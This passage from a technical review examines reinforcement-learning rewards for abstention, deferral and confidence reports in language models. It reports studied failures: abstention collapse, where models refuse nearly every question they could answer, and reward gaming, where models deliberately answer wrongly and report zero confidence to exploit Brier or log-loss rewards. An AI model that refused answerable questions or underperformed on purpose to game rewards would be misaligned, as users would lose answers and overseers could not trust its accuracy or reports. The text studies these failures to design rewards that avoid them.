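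The 7-billion-parameter version started out more cautious. Given the option to refuse, it answered only 51 per cent of the questions it was able to answer. Its median answer probability still collapsed within ten updates and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000. The median then recovered to 1.0, but the average was only 0.65, so many questions remained unanswered. The model's control rose to 0.93 within ten updates and then to 1.0. The researchers ran this experiment only once, so the timing of the recovery is uncertain.

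The full-model runs test the collapse but not the shift of the threshold to 0.5, because those runs did not divide by the standard deviation. All the models come from one family, and the researchers chose the mixture so that answering everything would lose points. A fixed choice between two symbols is also simpler than ordinary refusals, which can appear anywhere in a response and in any wording. The theorem that extends the analysis from the gate to whole responses assumes that answers and refusals use separate parameters, but in a real language model they share parameters. The experiments do show a collapse with shared parameters.

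It is harder to tell how often real training meets the conditions. Che and colleagues point to a public test from 2025 that scores models +1, −1 and 0. Only three of the more than 36 models in its first results scored above zero. Che and colleagues argue that a negative score implies an initial drift towards refusing to answer, provided the model refuses whenever its confidence is below a sharp threshold. They don't show that the models behave this way, and a developer's training questions may be easier than the test.

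### Mixed results at L = 1

TruthRL (Wei and others, 2025) trains models with GRPO and the scores +1, 0 and −1. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and others, 2026) credits it with reducing hallucinations, meaning confident false answers, by 19.1 per cent. Che and colleagues argue that this doesn't contradict their theory, because at L = 1 the intended threshold is already 0.5 and normalisation leaves it unchanged. A collapse would also require an average accuracy below 0.5, and accuracy may not be that low on carefully selected questions or questions that come with retrieved documents.

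Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, did see a collapse with the same scores. In their preliminary experiments, models quickly learned to abstain, often on every question, and their accuracy fell. Gao and colleagues trace this to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. If four responses are wrong and four abstain, each wrong answer gets a normalised advantage of −1 and each abstention gets +1, however small the difference in reward. Such groups were more common than groups with both abstentions and right answers, so training reinforced abstaining more often than it discouraged it.

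That signal is correct on questions the model can't answer, but it does harm when shared parameters spread it to questions the model could answer. Che and colleagues isolated this same mechanism with their control.

The results of their main comparison are less extreme. The table gives them for Llama-3.1-8B on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, with the average score at L = 1 calculated from the percentages.

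| Training | Right (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) | Score at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | −0.17 |
| GRPO, 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 0.13 |
| TruthRL's scores | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 0.23 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 0.26 |

Training with TruthRL's scores greatly reduced the Llama model's wrong answers and only slightly reduced its right ones, although its accuracy before training was low enough to meet the condition for collapse. The same training raised Qwen2.5-7B's abstentions from 32.5 to 83.0 per cent and nearly halved its right answers, from 23.0 to 11.9 per cent. With a penalty of L = 1 for each wrong answer, both trained models scored better than always abstaining. With a penalty of 4.5, however, the Llama model would score −0.17, so a model trained at L = 1 could do worse than always abstaining where errors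 are more serious.

### Adjusting the abstention reward

Several researchers respond to these failures by making the reward for abstaining depend on the question. In KARL, abstaining gets +1 if no response in the group is right, and the same −1 as a wrong answer if any response is. In the first of two training stages, some questions give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a group with no right answers produces no signal. In the second stage, all questions use the new rule.

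This protects against collapse because abstention is rarely rewarded. Suppose seven responses to a C question attempt an answer. The chance that all seven are wrong is 0.45⁷, or 0.4 per cent, so an eighth response that abstains almost never earns the reward. If the model were right only 20 per cent of the time, the chance would still be only 21 per cent. KARL therefore trains the model to answer many questions it usually gets wrong, which fits its higher rates of both right and wrong answers in the table.

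TIAR changes the advantage and leaves the rewards unchanged. If a share p of the attempted answers in a group are right, it adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstention after normalisation. This is the loss that abstaining avoids, 1 − p, minus the gain it gives up, p. Pan and colleagues first tried changing the reward. On hard questions this raised the group's average reward, which weakened the signal from the few right answers, and accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points.

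In the running example, the adjustment is negative for all three kinds (−0.90 on A, −0.50 on B and −0.10 on C) because the model is right more than half the time on each. This adjustment suits L = 1. For L = 4.5, the same reasoning gives 4.5 − 5.5p, which is positive on B and C. Neither version can get a model that has stopped answering to start again, because p is undefined for a group with no attempted answers.

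The evidence for TIAR is thin. Pan and colleagues compared it with TruthRL on 31 test sets, training each once on 656 questions. TIAR scored higher on a combined measure of precision and recall for abstentions on 17 of the 31 sets, which is close to what chance would give. Accuracy was almost the same, at 72.6 against 72.7 per cent. Both measures collapsed when the adjustment was reduced to 0.3 of its standard value.

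Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, studied models that search an encyclopaedia before answering multi-step questions. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal a fixed reward. With no reward for refusing, the model refused 1.7 per cent of questions and got 49.3 per cent right. With a refusal worth 0.05, it refused 99.9 per cent and got none right. At that value, a policy that maximised expected reward would answer whenever its chance of being right exceeded 5 per cent.

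Normalisation probably explains why such a small reward had such a large effect. In a group containing only wrong answers and refusals, a reward difference of 0.05 produces the same advantages as a difference of 1, and an untrained search model may produce many such groups. The model didn't collapse when Zhang and colleagues first trained it on 5,000 examples of successful searching. It then refused 23.9 per cent of questions with a refusal reward of 0.20, and 44.1 per cent with a reward of 0.80.

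The effect of adding unanswerable questions to the training data was no more predictable. When these questions made up 30 per cent of the data, the model without prior training refused 52.2 per cent of test questions, while the model with prior training refused 1.8 per cent.

AWA-RL estimates the model's accuracy p on each question before teaching it to abstain. It sets the reward for abstaining to 1 − p^γ, where a lower γ encourages more answers, and reduces that reward when the model abstains more often than expected. Without this reduction, and if the estimate is right, the model should answer when p is greater than 1 − p^γ. That means answering when p is above 0.5 for γ = 1, and above about 0.25 for γ = 0.2.

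After prior training, the best setting, γ = 0.2, raised the share of attempted answers that were right from 55.9 to 66.2 per cent compared with training without a refusal reward, but lowered the share of all questions answered correctly from 55.2 to 52.9 per cent. A fixed reward of 0.20 did worse on both measures, at 64.9 and 48.8 per cent. Without prior training, the model refused 24.6 per cent of questions instead of nearly all of them.

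AWA-RL's reward falls as the model's accuracy rises, so its best policy still uses a single threshold on p. TIAR's adjustment also changes sign at a single value of p. Both methods change how training reaches the threshold, but the result is a form of Chow's rule. Deferral to a particular expert would require a reward that depends on that expert's chance of being right on each question.

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) bases the reward on whether a question has an answer. A mathematics problem may lack one, for example, because it leaves out a necessary condition. Refusing an answerable question scores −1, worse than the 0 for a wrong answer. Refusing an unanswerable one scores 0.3, or 1.0 if the model also correctly explains what is missing. If the model would be right half the time on an answerable question, it should refuse without an explanation only when it is more than 83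 per cent sure that the question is unanswerable. That threshold falls to 60 per cent if the model can always give the right explanation. The reward never favours refusing an answerable question just because the model is unsure of the answer.

### Stopping in the middle of an answer

Language models often write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and their chance of being right changes as they write. Davidov and colleagues let the model abstain after any token. A right final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns a fixed reward r. If we ignore the KL penalty, the value of continuing is the probability that the final answer will be right, given the text so far. Under their rule, the model abstains as soon as this probability falls below r.

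Suppose the model is right on 55 per cent of C questions. After a few steps, half of its attempts have a 90 per cent chance of success and the other half have a 20 per cent chance. With r = 0.5, the model starts every question, continues the attempts that are likely to succeed and defers on the rest. Its expected reward is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. Deciding only at the start would give 0.55, because the model would answer every time.

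With r = 0.6, the rule stops before the first step, since 0.55 is below 0.6, and earns 0.60. Waiting to see which track the attempt takes would earn 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75. The rule ignores the value of waiting, which Davidov and colleagues acknowledge with a correction term when they compare it with rules that decide at a later fixed point. They prove that their rule always does at least as well as never abstaining or applying the same threshold once at the start. It also does at least as well as a check at a later fixed point if attempts whose value has dropped below r can't recover before then.

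They also prove that the rule is the best possible if the underlying model is already the best possible at answering, which is a very strong condition. Whether a response is right depends only on the question and the response's text, so a perfect model would write the best available response from the start. Its chance of success wouldn't change along the way, so it would never have a reason to stop halfway.

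Davidov and colleagues trained a small network to estimate, from the language model's internal state at each token, the chance that the final answer would be right. They trained it on finished attempts, labelling every token by whether the final answer was right. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Phi-3-mini was right 16 per cent of the time without abstention. When the system abstained on 90 per cent of problems, 64 per cent of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34 per cent for the best method that decided whether to abstain at the start or at a fixed point. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the figures were 43 per cent without abstention, 91 per cent with their method and 75 per cent for the best alternative.

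At an abstention rate of 10 per cent, stopping midway saved 63 to 86 per cent as many tokens as deciding at the start, and at a rate of 90 per cent it saved 92 to 95 per cent as many. A network trained on grade-school problems also worked well on competition problems without retraining.

Raising r makes the model stop more often and should make the remaining answers more accurate. The paper's own rule implies this, although the paper states the opposite in two places. If a designer sets r to the actual value of an expert's answer, the estimated chances of success have to be accurate. If the designer sets an abstention rate instead, the estimates only need to be in the right order, as with any coverage limit. On new problems, the achieved abstention rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average.

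In these tests, a separate network decides when to stop, and the stopping reward doesn't change the language model's parameters, so the collapse described above can't occur. Davidov and colleagues assume the stopping reward r is the same for every problem, but they suggest letting it depend on the question and the text so far. If the fallback were an expert, r would be the expert's chance of being right minus the fee, or 0.80 on a C question.

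## Does it help to train confidence first and set the threshold afterwards?

The collapse described in the previous section can happen only if the model can abstain during training. A designer can remove that option by training the model to answer every case and deciding afterwards which answers to use. That decision requires an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right, which can come from a second model or from the model itself.

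### Freezing the predictor

In two-stage deferral, the designer trains a predictor with an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy, freezes it, and then fits a function that decides which cases to pass on. Narasimhan and others (2022) proposed a post-hoc scheme in which this function learns to defer when the model's chance of error exceeds the cost of the expert.

We can get a loss for the second stage from the recipe for several experts. The frozen predictor becomes one more option, which costs 1 when its answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. With a single expert the options are "keep" and "defer", and a softmax gives them shares that add up to 1. Write h for the predictor's answer, m for the expert's, b for the fee and M for the highest possible cost, which is 1.05 in the running example. The loss on one case is

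−(M − [h ≠ y]) · log s_keep − (M − [m ≠ y] − b) · log s_defer.

As before, the best shares are proportional to the average weights.

| Kind of case | Average weight, keep | Average weight, defer | Best share, keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.41 |

The system defers when the share for keeping is below one half, so it hands over only C.

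The loss depends on whether the predictor's answers were right, not on its stated confidence. The overconfident model from earlier, which reported 0.82 on C and kept every case, would therefore defer C, and its average loss would fall from 0.25 to 0.167. But the second stage needs cases the predictor has not trained on. A flexible network can get almost all its training cases right. If the second stage reused those cases and the network got 99 per cent of the C cases right, the system would learn to keep C.

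Mao designs a family of second-stage losses for any number of experts and proves H-consistency bounds for them, which imply Bayes consistency. The losses are also realizable consistent when the cost of deferral is constant, but this result doesn't cover the moderator in the running example, whose errors make the cost vary from case to case.

Freezing the predictor removes one cause of underfitting, because the experts no longer lower its training target. The predictor learns from every label, still works when the expert is unavailable, and needs no retraining when the fee changes or a new expert arrives. But it can't specialise in the cases it will keep. In the two-group example, this left errors that joint training could have avoided. In the 2023 experiments of Mozannar and colleagues, two-stage training did much worse than joint training on the simulated tasks but nearly as well on the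 tasks with human answers. Two-stage training therefore seems to lose little when the predictor is flexible and the expert's strengths aren't sharply divided.

### Scoring a confidence report

Che and colleagues apply the same idea to language models. During training, the model answers every question and states its probability of being right. The designer sets a threshold on that probability only after training. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 4.5 times the reward for a right one, the system shows only answers with a stated probability above 0.818. If the penalty later falls to equal the reward, the designer lowers the threshold to 0.5 without retraining the model.

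The report needs a score that is highest on average when the report is honest, which is called a proper score. Che and colleagues use the Brier score, based on the squared gap between the report and the outcome. With Y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is 1 − (Y − c)². If the model is right with probability q, the average reward is

1 − q(1 − q) − (c − q)²,

which is highest at c = q. Its slope with respect to the report is 2(q − c), so a model that reports 0.82 on C cases gets a push of −0.54 towards the true figure of 0.55. The push shrinks only as the report becomes honest. In the previous section, the push on the answer gate also shrank when the model stopped answering, but here the model always answers.

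A penalty for moving away from the starting model does little harm. Suppose the penalty is β/2 times the squared change in the report, the starting report on C is 0.95 and β is 0.05. The report then settles at 0.56 instead of 0.55.

### Why the Brier score needs a reward for being right

The model can also raise its reward by changing q, its chance of being right. If it reports q honestly, its average Brier reward is 1 − q + q², which has slope 2q − 1. The slope is negative when q is below one half, so the model gains by becoming less accurate and honestly reporting it. On questions where it is right a fifth of the time, it averages 0.84 by trying, but gets 1 by deliberately answering wrong and reporting zero confidence.

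Adding a reward α for each right answer changes the average to 1 + (α − 1)q + q² and the slope to α − 1 + 2q.

| Chance of being right | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberately wrong, report 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.84 | 1.04 | 1.24 |
| 0.55 (kind C) | 0.75 | 1.30 | 1.85 |
| 0.75 (kind B) | 0.81 | 1.56 | 2.31 |
| 0.95 (kind A) | 0.95 | 1.90 | 2.85 |

Without a correctness reward, an answer certain to be wrong scores higher than even an honest attempt at A. At α = 1, trying is always better, but the slope is zero when q is zero, so a model that is always wrong gets no initial push to improve. When α is above 1, the slope is positive everywhere, so Che and colleagues recommend a weight greater than 1.

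Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, derive a more general condition. They let a right answer earn f(c) and a wrong one g(c), where f rises and g falls with the reported confidence. Near the honest report, a small change in c has almost no effect on the expected reward. When q rises slightly, the expected reward therefore changes at a rate of f(q) − g(q). This gap is smallest at zero confidence, so a proper scheme never favours lower accuracy if

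f(0) ≥ g(0).

In other words, at zero confidence a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. In Che and colleagues' scheme, these rewards are α and 1, which gives the same limit on α. Tan and colleagues accept α = 1, a scheme they credit to Damani and others, because the expected reward still rises with accuracy everywhere above zero.

They also connect these schemes to the exam scores behind Chow's rule. Suppose an examiner draws a threshold t after the model has given its answer and its confidence report c. If c is below t, the examiner counts the answer as an abstention, which scores 0. Otherwise a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −t/(1 − t). If the examiner draws t with density 2(1 − t), the average score is 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. This is the Brier reward with α = 1, minus a constant. Training the report this way prepares the model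 for all thresholds at once, so the designer can choose one later.

### Results for mandatory reports

In the simulations with two types of question, the report design came close to the best possible policy at L = 4.5. With a strong signal of the question's type, the system answered 44.2 per cent of questions and scored 0.194, compared with 46.9 per cent and 0.199 for the best policy. With a medium signal, it answered 24.6 per cent, compared with 25.9 per cent for the best policy. Models trained to abstain had answered no questions in either setting.

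The simulations also show why the threshold should stay out of the training reward. When Che and colleagues made the Brier reward constant below the threshold, reports in that range got no training signal. In one run with a threshold of 0.750, the learned confidence fell to 0.7499 and stayed there. The score was still weakly proper, meaning an honest report never did worse than any other, but it no longer distinguished among reports below the threshold.

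They then trained Qwen2.5 models on the mixture that had made the abstaining models collapse, with α = 2 and a threshold of 0.818. A linear readout of the model's internal state produced the report. In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 0.47 to between 0.78 and 0.81, and accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.69. The Brier score (here the average squared error of the reports; lower is better) fell from 0.27 to 0.22. In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 0.42 to 0.98, final accuracy was 0.94, and the final Brier score was 0.05.

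Nothing collapsed, but the results are weaker evidence that the reports separate right answers from wrong ones. If the model were right 69 per cent of the time, reporting 0.69 for every question would give a Brier score of 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.21. For the larger model, a constant report of 0.94 would score about 0.06. If accuracy and Brier score cover the same questions, the reports did roughly as well as a constant would. Much of the gain may therefore come from more accurate answers and better average confidence. Che and colleagues identify the readout as the main limit. On questions that the smaller model got right more than 90 per cent of the time, fewer than half of the initial reports cleared the threshold.

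The theory also allows for an imperfect readout, but the guarantee is loose. The loss from using wrong reports is at most (1 + L) times the average error of the reports. At L = 4.5 and an average error of 0.05, this bound is 0.275, more than the 0.242 that the best policy earns in the running example. The actual loss is usually smaller, because an error matters only when it moves a report across the threshold.

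### Comparing calibration rewards

Tan and colleagues trained three small language models to solve problems and state their confidence in words, comparing rewards that met their condition with rewards that didn't. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. BigMath and DeepMath-103K are sets of mathematics problems. HotpotQA-Modified contains questions about supplied texts, two of which the researchers removed at random, so the texts needed to answer a hard question may be missing.

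| Reward | Meets the condition | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Yes, weakly | 32.3 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 21.0 |
| Brier score only | No | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Log loss only | No | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness plus log loss | No | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 2.0 |
| Correctness plus twice the Brier score | No | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 9.6 |
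| Correctness plus Brier score | Yes | 31.2 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 20.3 |

The Brier score and the log loss are both proper, but models trained with either one alone gave almost no correct answers on any dataset. Models trained with rewards that failed the condition sometimes gave non-answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which earns the highest possible reward under the Brier score.

Doubling the Brier term is the same as setting α = 0.5. Deliberate errors then raise the expected reward on questions that the model would get right less than half the time. On HotpotQA-Modified, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, which suggests that the model made deliberate errors selectively. With log loss, the break-even point is higher, at about 65 per cent, and accuracy fell further. But the incentive alone doesn't determine the result. On the hard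 BigMath questions, doubling the Brier term hardly changed accuracy, although the model was right on only a third of them. On DeepMath, accuracy fell to zero even on easy questions, where the model trained for correctness alone was right 53 per cent of the time. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when models exploit the reward.

Smaller violations may be harmless. When the researchers weighted the log loss by about 0.19, answering wrongly on purpose raised the expected reward only on questions that the model would get right less than about 1.3 per cent of the time, and accuracy stayed close to what the correctness reward produced. Restricting reported confidence to between about 0.5 and 99.5 per cent would remove the incentive, because the expected reward would then never fall as accuracy rises.

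Among rewards that meet the condition, a designer can choose which mistakes to penalise more heavily. The Brier penalty is the squared gap between the reported confidence and the true chance of being right, so reports of 0.75 and 0.35 on a C case both lose 0.04. Under a scheme that gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, the overconfident report loses 0.065 and the underconfident one 0.035. This scheme and the plain Brier combination both gave good calibration on BigMath, while the model trained for correctness alone was overconfident. But the asymmetric scheme lowered accuracy on the hard DeepMath problems from 41.9 to 29.2 per cent, a drop that doesn't follow from the condition on rewards.

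### Training the policy or selecting its answers

The confidence estimate can also come from a separate model. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with reinforcement learning, starting from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model received a short factual question and a threshold τ. A right answer scored 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and "IDK" 0. These are the exam scores from earlier divided by 1 + L.

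The first approach was to train the model itself with this reward at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. Four versions differed in how many responses they compared at once, whether each question appeared with several thresholds, and whether the reward changed with the threshold in the prompt. There were twelve runs, three of each version.

For the second approach, the researchers froze the model and collected four answers to each of 2,000 training questions. They trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, to predict from the question and the answer whether the answer matched the reference. They used another 500 questions to adjust the adapter's probabilities, and the system showed an answer only if its adjusted probability exceeded τ. They compared this selector with a filter that needs less compute, which asks the original model whether its answer is true and adjusts that probability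 in the same way.

The table shows results averaged over two thresholds, 0.65 and 0.85, that were not used in policy training. The systems answered new questions from TriviaQA, the source of the training questions, and from NQ-Open, a different dataset.

| System | TriviaQA score | TriviaQA coverage (%) | TriviaQA errors among answers (%) | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −0.141 | 79.4 | 42.9 | −0.279 |
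| Best policy-trained version | 0.009 | 27.6 | 22.1 | −0.023 |
| Filter, unadjusted | −0.075 | 71.0 | 35.7 | −0.229 |
| Filter, adjusted | 0.024 | 20.2 | 23.0 | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 0.042 | 30.9 | 14.5 | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA the selector answered more questions than the adjusted filter and made fewer errors. It scored 0.018 higher, with a 99 per cent interval of 0.010 to 0.026, and it scored higher in all three runs. Most of the gain in coverage came at the stricter threshold, where the selector released about a fifth of the 2,000 answers and the filter released only two.

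Adjusting the filter's probabilities raised its score by 0.099 without changing how it ranked the answers. The selector also ranked them better, giving a random right answer a higher probability than a random wrong one 85 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the filter. A control that fitted a simple curve to the filter's score using the selector's training labels gained nothing, so the selector's improvement came from learning new features of the questions and answers.

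The comparisons among policy-trained versions were inconclusive because the results varied widely between runs. The runs were short, with 504 questions and 252 updates each, so they don't show that reinforcement learning can't work here, but Terven and colleagues identify one obstacle. If all the sampled responses attempt an answer, raising τ lowers every reward by the same amount. Training subtracts the average reward of the other responses, which cancels the change, so the model learns nothing about the threshold from that group.

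On NQ-Open, the selector still ranked answers better than the filter but scored lower than always abstaining would have. At τ = 0.65, at most 35 per cent of released answers should be wrong, but 46 per cent were. The researchers had adjusted the probabilities on TriviaQA and didn't refit them for NQ-Open. A threshold set afterwards works well only if the probabilities are calibrated on the questions the system actually receives, so a designer may need a few hundred labelled cases from each new source.

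The labels were also imperfect. A human review of 150 responses found 40 correct answers that the exact-match grader had marked wrong. Correcting these labels left the selector's advantage on TriviaQA almost unchanged, at 0.018, but the review covered a small and deliberately uneven sample. Because the selector was trained on the same grader's labels, it partly learned to predict which correct answers the grader would accept.

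### When reports reflect commitment

Kumaran and others (2026) found that the confidence a language model reports tracks its commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. If so, a threshold would let through wrong answers to which the model is strongly committed. The unanimous but wrong answers to medical questions in the queueing experiments show a similar problem.

A proper score partly answers this objection, because the reward depends on whether the answer was right. If the model is equally committed to its right and wrong answers on C, training can still lower its reported confidence from 0.90 to 0.55, and the threshold then withholds those answers. But training can't create a distinction that the model's internal state lacks, so the report would be calibrated but still the same for every C answer.

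Che and colleagues acknowledge that their readout doesn't test confidence stated in words. Tan and colleagues did test it, and on BigMath the combined reward produced well-calibrated statements. However, the model samples the confidence it states, so a version of the vanishing signal returns. A model that almost always reports 0 rarely tries another value, so it gets little signal to change. Che and colleagues consider this harmless in practice because language models start out overconfident. But a reward that fails the condition above can drive a model to zero confidence, and it would recover slowly from there.

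### Feedback that remains

Setting the threshold after training removes the model's reward for deferring a case, but deferrals can still feed back into the model in the other three ways.

- **Missing labels.** A proper score needs to know whether each answer was right. If only deferred cases get labels, an inflated report on C still goes uncorrected. The labelled cases also all have low reports, so a correction fitted to them may be wrong above the threshold.
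- **The expert's answers as labels.** A score that compares the model's answers with the moderator's teaches the model to report its probability of agreeing with the moderator. In the running example, the honest report on A then falls from 0.95 to 0.86. The model would still answer A at L = 4.5, but not at L = 9, where the threshold is 0.90.
- **A changing expert.** The threshold determines how many cases the moderator receives. If the moderator's accuracy falls with the number of cases, a designer who keeps resetting the threshold to match the moderator's latest accuracy can alternate between deferring all of C and none of it, just as a retrained model did.
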